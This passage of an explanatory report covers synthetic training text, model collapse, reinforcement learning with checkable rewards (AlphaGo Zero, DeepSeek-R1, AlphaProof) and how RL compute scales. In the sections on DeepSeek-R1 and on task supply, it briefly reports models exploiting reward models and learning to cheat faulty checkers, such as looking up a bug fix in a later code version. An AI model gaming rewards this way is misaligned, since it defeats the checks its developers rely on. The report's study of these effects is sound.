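Surprisingly, rewrites of 4 billion tokens could beat 70 billion tokens of fresh human text. This may be partly because SynPro presents facts as questions and answers, the same format as the tests. Its reward for useful text would encourage this format, because it was based on FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions and answers. On HellaSwag, which instead tests choosing how a passage continues, the 2-billion-parameter model scored lower with SynPro (53.9%) than with fresh human text (56.5%). But format can't explain everything, because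 the 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro model also predicted held-out web text better than the model trained by repetition.

The method worked almost as well without a stronger model to do the rewriting. When Yu and Xiong built the rewriter from their own 400-million-parameter model, the gain in effective text was still 4.8×. But the graders were still outside models, and one had been trained to judge faithfulness on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini.

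Training and running the rewriter took 19% of the total computing time for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. If a leading lab could get 3.4 times as much use out of its text, it could use roughly 12 times as much compute before running short of text. At recent rates, compute grows by that much in a little over a year and a half.

### How far these experiments are from the frontier

All of these runs are tiny beside the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took.

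| Experiment | Largest run, FLOP | DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | 10²² | 1,000 times as much |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce text | 2 × 10²¹ | 5,000 times as much |
| Kang and colleagues | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8,000 times as much |
| Yu and Xiong | 8 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 times as much |

The scarce-text experiments also used far less text than frontier labs do. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are more than 6,000 times the 5 billion that Roberts and colleagues used. Most common facts already appear many times in different words in a corpus that large, so rewriting it may add less variety than rewriting a small one. Rewriting might help more with rare facts, which appear only once or twice even in a very large corpus. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

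Earlier research that Roberts and colleagues review found that rewrites still helped in larger training runs, on trillions of tokens, and that using a rewriting model with more than about 3 billion parameters added little benefit. Rewrites are now a standard part of several published pretraining datasets. Developers evidently find them useful, but this doesn't show that developers could manage with much less human text.

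### How rare content disappears

Most of the experiments above involved a single round of rewriting human text and training a new model on the rewrites. Repeating this process can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety of the one before.

The basic cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. On average, one of them will mention the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained the same way.

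If a fact has probability q of appearing in each document and the dataset contains M documents, the chance of losing it in one generation is (1 − q)^M, or about e^(−qM). Losses build up over several generations because a fact that appears less often than expected in one dataset is more likely to vanish from the next. The table assumes that every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly and generates a dataset of the same size to train the next one.

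| Expected mentions at the start | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Rare knowledge disappears quickly, long before common knowledge does. Real models also make mistakes in learning, which add to the loss.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It proves that in this idealised setting, every document eventually ends up the same. It also reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, in which each new generation was trained on the previous one's continuations of Wikipedia text. Later generations were worse at predicting the real text. They produced more text to which the original model gave a high probability, but also some that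 the original would almost never have written. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

Two details limit how far the experiment's results apply to a lab. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones. And when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

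### Keeping the human text

Labs can keep their human text when they add synthetic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if each generation's newly generated text replaces the old data or is added to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When they replaced the old data, the loss rose from generation to generation, and by the eighth a model was producing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When they added to the old data, the loss stayed level or fell.

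Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team ran a version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Quality still declined, though more slowly. The larger dataset therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of keeping the original text.

For simple linear models, the difference can be calculated. Take the error of the first model, trained on real data, as 1.

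| Training data for each new model | Error after n generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed size | n | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing dataset | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

When data accumulates, the output added in generation n is 1/n of the total. Its random errors shift the next model by about 1/n, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum of these additions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, over any number of generations. If each model instead trains only on the latest output, the sum has no upper limit even when that dataset grows each generation, although it rises slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that growing the dataset fast enough can prevent collapse, but that it must grow even faster if the models' estimates are biased.

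The evidence for accumulation is somewhat indirect because the language experiments contained no human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as the original data. These simple stories also contain few rare facts that a model could lose. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

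Yu and Xiong ran a more realistic test. In their main experiments, they kept the human text and added each new set of rewrites to the earlier ones. When they discarded the earlier rewrites instead, the gain in effective text fell from 5.2× to 2.8×.

### Can a mixture still collapse?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues mathematically that keeping human text in the data isn't enough to prevent collapse. If synthetic text makes up a fixed share of the data, the loss eventually levels off as the dataset grows, at a higher value than human text alone would achieve. Giving the synthetic text less weight doesn't solve the problem unless its share shrinks towards zero. Kang and colleagues cite a share of 1% as enough to cause this kind of collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) puts it as low as 0.1%.

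This argument uses a different meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many generations. *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether one generation's synthetic text prevents a model from reaching the loss it could reach with unlimited human text. Accumulation can keep the error bounded and still leave the model short of that loss.

The rewriting law helps explain why experiments have still found gains from mixtures. If the test text comes from exactly the same source as the human training text, E(R) is lowest with no rewrites, as the theory predicts, and the small increases in loss on ordinary web pages fit this. But a lab wants its model to do well on many kinds of text and task, and web text is an imperfect match for most of them. Rewrites can bring the training mixture closer to these targets. The theory's prediction is also relative to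 training on unlimited human text, which a lab facing a shortage doesn't have.

In Kang and colleagues' single-generation experiments, rewrites mixed with web text caused no decline at the scales they tested or projected, while generated textbooks often raised the loss in ways that resembled the theory's predictions. A likely reason is that each rewrite starts from a human document, so if a lab rewrites every document, rare subjects come up as often as they did in the original text. A model that writes from scratch has to produce those subjects without a source document.

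Even accumulating data is not mathematically guaranteed to prevent collapse. *When Models Don’t Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data approaches zero. It also gives cases where some of those assumptions fail and models collapse very quickly, even when all the original data is kept. Nobody has shown which of these results better describes large language models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable without human data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls keeping human text in the mixture the standard remedy. It adds that relying on only a few sources of synthetic text makes a model more fragile.

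### Filtering synthetic text

Filtering can remove some errors before the next model learns them. Yu and Xiong offer the clearest figures, although they built the checks into the rewriter's training instead of applying them afterwards. Before this training, only 35% of the rewriter's structured texts contained a relevant question and an answer that the source supported, compared with 96% after it. The gain in effective text dropped from 5.2× to 2.1× without the reward for faithfulness, and to 1.7× without the reward for good writing.

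A filter can also make text less varied if it favours a particular style. When the rewriter was rewarded for quality but not for faithfulness, its paraphrases drifted further from their sources than the untrained rewriter's did. With both rewards, the paraphrases kept almost the same spread of subjects as the human documents but were still somewhat more predictable, so even careful rewriting lost some unusual material.

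Labs know which documents they have generated, but the web contains a growing amount of unlabelled model-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models in these experiments can stay fluent while their facts deteriorate, which makes the damage hard to notice. It also found that earlier studies of collapse gave no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Roberts and colleagues dealt with this by dropping every web page collected in 2023 or later. That works for an experiment, but a lab that did the same would lose nearly everything people have written about the years since.

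## What can a model learn from tasks with checkable answers?

A model can learn to solve problems without being shown how, as long as a program can check its answers and some of its attempts succeed. Game-playing programs have overtaken the best human players this way, and language models have become far better at mathematics and programming. Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. So far there is limited evidence that the gains carry over to work that a program can't check.

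Unlike self-grading and rewriting, a checkable reward brings in information from outside the model, but each pass or fail adds at most one bit on average. Predictable results add less, averaging 0.81 bits for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.08 bits for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

Checkers differ in how much human knowledge they need. For most mathematics problems, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so someone must have solved the problem already. For code tests, someone must work out the correct output. A proof checker needs no stored answer, so it can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before.

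### Board games without human examples

AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in 2017. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, spending more of them on promising moves. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then reduces

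(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

- z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it.
- πₐ is the probability of move a according to the search, and pₐ is the network's own probability for that move.

(The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's parameters small.) The network learns to predict what the search would choose, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

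After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. Imitating people made that network stronger at first and better at predicting experts' moves, but it also limited how well the network could play, and the self-taught program beat it within a day of starting to train.

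In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to other games. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against it. They used 5,000 chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so most of the chips were producing data.

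Several features of board games made this possible. The rules are exact, so the program can simulate the consequences of any move. The result is clear enough for a computer to score. Every position follows from the same starting position, so nobody has to supply new problems. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. Go has other convenient properties, such as a board that looks the same when rotated, but AlphaZero succeeded without using that one.

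A language model solving a mathematics problem may have a clear result to learn from, but it has no opponent to set it harder problems. It also can't use a low-compute simulation to predict whether a line of reasoning will lead to a correct answer.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented example of training a language model this way. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without showing it any worked solutions. The prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the requested format, with equal weight. DeepSeek didn't use reward models at this stage because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

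The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns their scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

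| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If every attempt gets the same score, each score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

An older method, PPO, compares each attempt with a prediction from a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Like PPO, it limits how much a single update can change the model, and it includes a KL penalty similar to the one in RLHF. DeepSeek set this penalty very low and, every 400 training steps, replaced the copy of the model used to measure it with a more recent one. R1-Zero could therefore move far from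 its base model over 10,400 steps.

The accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Both final scores were above the average for human competitors. The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this.

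With 32 questions per step, the whole run involved about 5.3 million attempts. Their correctness scores, at no more than one bit each, would fit in 0.7 megabytes. A small amount of outside information can support a great deal of learning if the learner does enough computation with it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random moves, and the results of its 4.9 million games contained even less information. So the small size of the scores doesn't show that nearly all the skill was already in DeepSeek's base model, though DeepSeek does give pretraining much of the credit. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

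### Why the tasks run out

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Success rate (p) | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | almost all |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that, a task may be impossible. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Almost every group of 16 attempts would still include both successes and failures at that rate, so the reason is presumably that the model learns more from harder tasks.

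A lab therefore keeps using up its tasks as the model improves. It can include tasks the model can't solve yet, which may become useful later, but it eventually needs harder ones. For R1, DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus 8,000 real software bugs to fix. Many came from exams, competitions and public code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

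Checkers can also depend on human data. DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests for 7,655 competition programming problems that had no public tests. DeepSeek then selected among the tests using solutions that programmers had already submitted, running correct solutions to remove invalid tests and incorrect ones to find the tests that caught mistakes.

A faulty checker can teach a model to cheat, which Barber and Denain's interviewees named as their main concern about quality. One described a model that could look up the fix for a software bug in a later version of the same code. Tests also don't ensure that code is well designed, so a model can earn a high reward for programs that are hard to maintain.

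### Models that set their own tasks

Tasks that a model writes for itself might replace the opponent that board games provide. Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles. *SPADE* (2026) describes three kinds of puzzle, each built from a program, an input and an output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that matched given examples. Running the code showed whether an answer was right, so the model could set a puzzle without knowing its solution. The method started from a single program that returned its input unchanged.

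For setting a puzzle, the model earned

1 − (share of attempts that solved it)

A puzzle received no reward if every attempt solved it, and a reward of 0.75 if a quarter of attempts did. Because the reward rises as fewer attempts succeed, such a method has to withhold it when none do. Otherwise, impossible puzzles would receive the highest reward.

Absolute Zero removes the need for people to write each task, but it restricts the tasks to those a computer can run. *Tool-R0* (2026) makes this criticism and applies self-play to the use of software tools. One model generates tasks and another learns to solve them, with no outside examples. *Tool-R0* reports sustained gains.

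Other methods use a similar division between an examiner and a student. *π-Play* (2026) argues that the student usually gets only one score for a long series of actions, which doesn't show which actions helped. It instead records how the examiner constructed each question and uses that record to guide the student token by token. However, unlike a running program, an examiner that writes both the question and the answer may get the answer wrong.

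### Translated problems in AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Most of its tasks are problems translated into Lean from ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that people had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million existing problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

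An unfaithful translation could still be useful, because it gave AlphaProof a statement to try to prove or disprove, and Lean could check the attempt. A translation error therefore only changed which problem the model practiced on, whereas in most settings an error in synthetic data teaches the model something false.

Before RL, AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from scratch. AlphaProof's RL took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The network generates possible proof steps, and a search explores them as in AlphaZero. The system loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

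For especially hard problems, the system also generated many variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying again. Hubert and colleagues tested how much the extra computation helped.

| Method | Average compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
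| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variations | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variations | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solved up to twice as many problems.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variations of the problem. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored one point below a gold medal. Experts had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and a Gemini model had suggested candidate answers for problems that asked for an answer.

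AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and on past Olympiads it solved 20% of combinatorics problems but 76% of those in number theory. A perfect checker evidently doesn't make every subject equally easy to learn. In 2026 other AI systems solved several famous open problems, although Hubert and colleagues had expected research mathematics to be even harder because it requires new concepts as well as proofs.

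### Does RL add new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero shows that RL can produce abilities in a model that starts with none. A language model already has many abilities before RL begins, so it is harder to tell whether the training adds any. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually estimate this chance by having the model make n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

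Consider a model that faces two problems, A and B.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. In the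 researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

The trained models could solve almost no problems that the original models couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce but had added no fundamentally new reasoning. Six RL methods, including GRPO, gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised scores no matter how many attempts the models were given.

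Lucky guesses could distort such a test. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found at least one with valid reasoning for five of six hard AIME problems that the original model had solved, leaving out one unclear case. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing can't explain the whole result.

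Coverage might shrink partly because of how the group-relative update works. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, the model learns nothing from the problem, while training on easier problems still changes the model and may make the rare solution rarer. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight in their main comparison. Using groups of 32 improved pass@k slightly, as this explanation would predict, but the original model still solved more problems when both models were given enough attempts.

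The best-known reply was ProRL, a 2025 method from researchers at NVIDIA, who argued that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically updated the copy of the model they measured progress against, as DeepSeek had. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. This is consistent with what Yue and colleagues measured, since their paper left open whether more RL would change the result.

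Later papers have proposed how new abilities could arise. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that RL makes a model better at simple steps it can already do, which lets it build long solutions that the original model never produced. Gains at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a ten-step proof, so in practice only the trained model could find a sufficiently long solution. Whether that is a new ability or an old one made more reliable is partly a matter of definition.

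*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also responds to Yue and colleagues, arguing that training on tasks in the right order can take a model beyond its original limits. This fits the same reasoning, because a model has to practise the steps on problems it sometimes solves before it can solve much longer ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined what RL changes within an answer. They used a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and a version they had trained with GRPO. The original model wrote the answers, but whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This happened for about 4% of tokens.

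| Model | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% |
| Original, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original, with its own most likely token at the points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| Original, with the trained model's token at those points | 18.4% |
| Trained with RL | 19.3% |

(The model in the third row also began with "Alright".) A few choices therefore account for about nine-tenths of the improvement, and the opening word alone accounts for about a third. The word helps partly because it leads the model to answer in a longer style. Making the original model favour its more probable answers did not consistently improve its results on these problems, so RL had done more than that.

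The mixed model also solved 67.5% of problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the narrowing Yue and colleagues found may therefore be avoidable, although the mixed method is too slow for ordinary use because it runs both models for every token.

Zhang and colleagues' result shows where the trained model's choices matter, but the original model couldn't have made those choices by itself. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much RL added. A chess master who replaced one in 25 of a beginner's moves could transform the beginner's results, and the master's skill would lie in knowing which moves to replace.

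The forecast depends on whether training can keep bringing harder problems within reach. RL doesn't need to invent wholly new kinds of reasoning to do this, but it does need to preserve the rare successes that later training would build on. The narrowing in short runs suggests that this won't happen automatically. AlphaProof is stronger evidence that it can happen, at least where a search can explore many alternatives and a checker can verify every step.

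### Does the skill transfer to tasks that no program can grade?

Supporters of transfer expect habits such as checking work and considering alternatives to be useful in any subject. A model might learn them from mathematics and apply them to legal advice or a business plan. When Moonshot trained its judge on tasks with checkable answers, it likewise expected the judge to become more accurate on subjective ones.

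*DeepSeek-R1* provides some direct evidence. DeepSeek took the best reasoning from the experimental R1-Zero, rewrote it to be more readable with help from people and models, and trained a new version on it. DeepSeek then trained that version with RL on reasoning tasks. Next, it trained the model on examples that included ordinary writing and question answering, and finished with RL that combined checkable rewards with scores from reward models.

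| Test | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, preferred responses | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, preferred responses | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

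Reasoning RL helped a lot with exam questions in many subjects, so the gains spread beyond mathematics and code, though exam questions also have definite answers. On the two tests that measure which responses a judge prefers, one score rose about six points and the other fell about four. Both rose sharply only in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards for the kind of response these tests measure.

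That late improvement may also overstate the gain in quality. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model made using ArenaHard's prompt format. The final model may partly have learned to give answers that such judges rate highly. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. Its paper describes pure RL on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, as an open challenge.

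People who build training tasks have also seen limits to transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well to other abilities. Labs have been expanding into spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases, where a program can compare the result with a correct one. This suggests that they don't expect mathematics and code to be enough, though they might do it even if transfer were strong, since direct practice is usually more efficient.

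Rewarding correct answers may also fail to teach good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such rewards didn't ensure that the written reasoning was enough for another model to work out the answer, or that it influenced the answer the model gave. If a model can earn the reward without sound reasoning, it may learn less that carries over to subjects where nobody can check the conclusion.

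Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for transfer by doing self-play directly on open-ended tasks. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model looks for another's weak points and writes hints, and the second learns to answer as if it had the hints. The paper reports that models improved without any outside checker, and presents this as proof that they can improve using only their own feedback. The stalls and collapses in earlier self-grading experiments are a reason to be cautious about how far such improvement can go. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) still listed self-play on tasks that no program can verify among its "blue-sky directions" for research.

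## How much does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

More RL compute keeps improving language models, but in the published results each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. The first gains took little compute because labs started with very little RL. How much further RL can improve models depends on better training recipes, harder tasks and stronger base models as well as on compute.

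### Reading the slopes from OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made the best-known case that RL scales badly. In October 2025, he compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute. The other plots it against inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question, mostly to write out its reasoning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes are logarithmic and each spans about a 100-fold range.

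Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so matching the gain from x times the inference compute takes x² times the RL compute. Tripling inference compute raises accuracy about as much as using ten times the RL compute, and going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

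The 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, or 16.5 per tenfold, a gain of 60 points would take a factor of about 4,000. OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range. At that rate, 60 points would take a factor of about 7,000.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison doesn't test the rule.

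On this account, RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord estimated that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, which then wrote about 30 times as much per answer. A company pays for training once but for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

### Why the first gains were cheap

If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a lab can multiply it by ten with little effect on the total bill. Each further tenfold increase costs much more but, by Ord's rule, brings the same improvement.

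| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining compute | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimated that labs had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference*, a companion essay, describes RL as the replacement for growth in pretraining, which had stalled. If RL is also becoming too expensive to scale, the main remaining way to get better answers from more compute is to run models for longer on each question.

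Ord's most pessimistic figure is that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match one step in the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which two earlier estimates equate to about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord squares the 1,000 because the calculation assumes that performance rises half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute on a logarithmic scale. The result is very sensitive to these slopes. If they were equal, the increase would be 1,000 times.

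In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI argued that the slopes could well be steeper than Ord thought. Ord's data consists of a few points on charts without numbers, from a time when OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. ScaleRL, a better training recipe, has since shown more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. That would be enough to close the gap Ord measured, though researchers tested ScaleRL with much less compute than OpenAI used.

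Epoch AI agreed that extra thinking is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking, and the exchange rate between RL and inference compute doesn't apply to those.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord suggested that the returns are poor because RL gives a model much less information to learn from than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a new token carries only about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and about 3 bits once it can also use the context. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model learns at most one bit from an entire attempt.

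| Kind of training | Bits per token | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 | – |
| RL, 10,000 tokens per attempt | at most 0.0001 | 1/30,000 |
| RL, 1 million tokens per attempt | at most 0.000001 | 1/3,000,000 |

Early reasoning models typically used 10,000 tokens per attempt at a competition mathematics problem. Ord guesses that models use a million tokens per attempt at software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The ratio would get worse as labs train models on longer projects.

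These figures are upper limits on the information available, and a bit of information about success may be much more useful than a bit about wording. Ord gives the example of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, whose exact wording is of little use to anyone. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with very little feedback about success.

Partial scores help only a little. If a grader gives eight equally likely scores, each attempt yields 3 bits instead of 1, which is a small gain against a gap of 30,000. Feedback within the attempt can add far more. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, describes one method in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Its model's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a missing tool barely affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's new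 probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint. This method gives feedback on individual tokens, but something has to identify the mistake and write the hint. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that models which grade intermediate steps also use compute, which offsets some of the gain in information.

The information argument doesn't fully explain the charts either. If a model always learned 30,000 times less from RL per unit of compute, RL's line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The line is shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, which happens if attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times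 as many steps, which alone could halve the slope. A lab can counter this by penalising unnecessarily long answers.

Ord guessed that scarce information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than the depth. A model would become very good at the kinds of task it practised but pick up fewer unexpected skills than it did from pretraining.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for this. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. As a counterexample, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that reasoning models learned to work out where a photograph was taken, which their developers hadn't explicitly trained them to do.

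### Ceilings and speed

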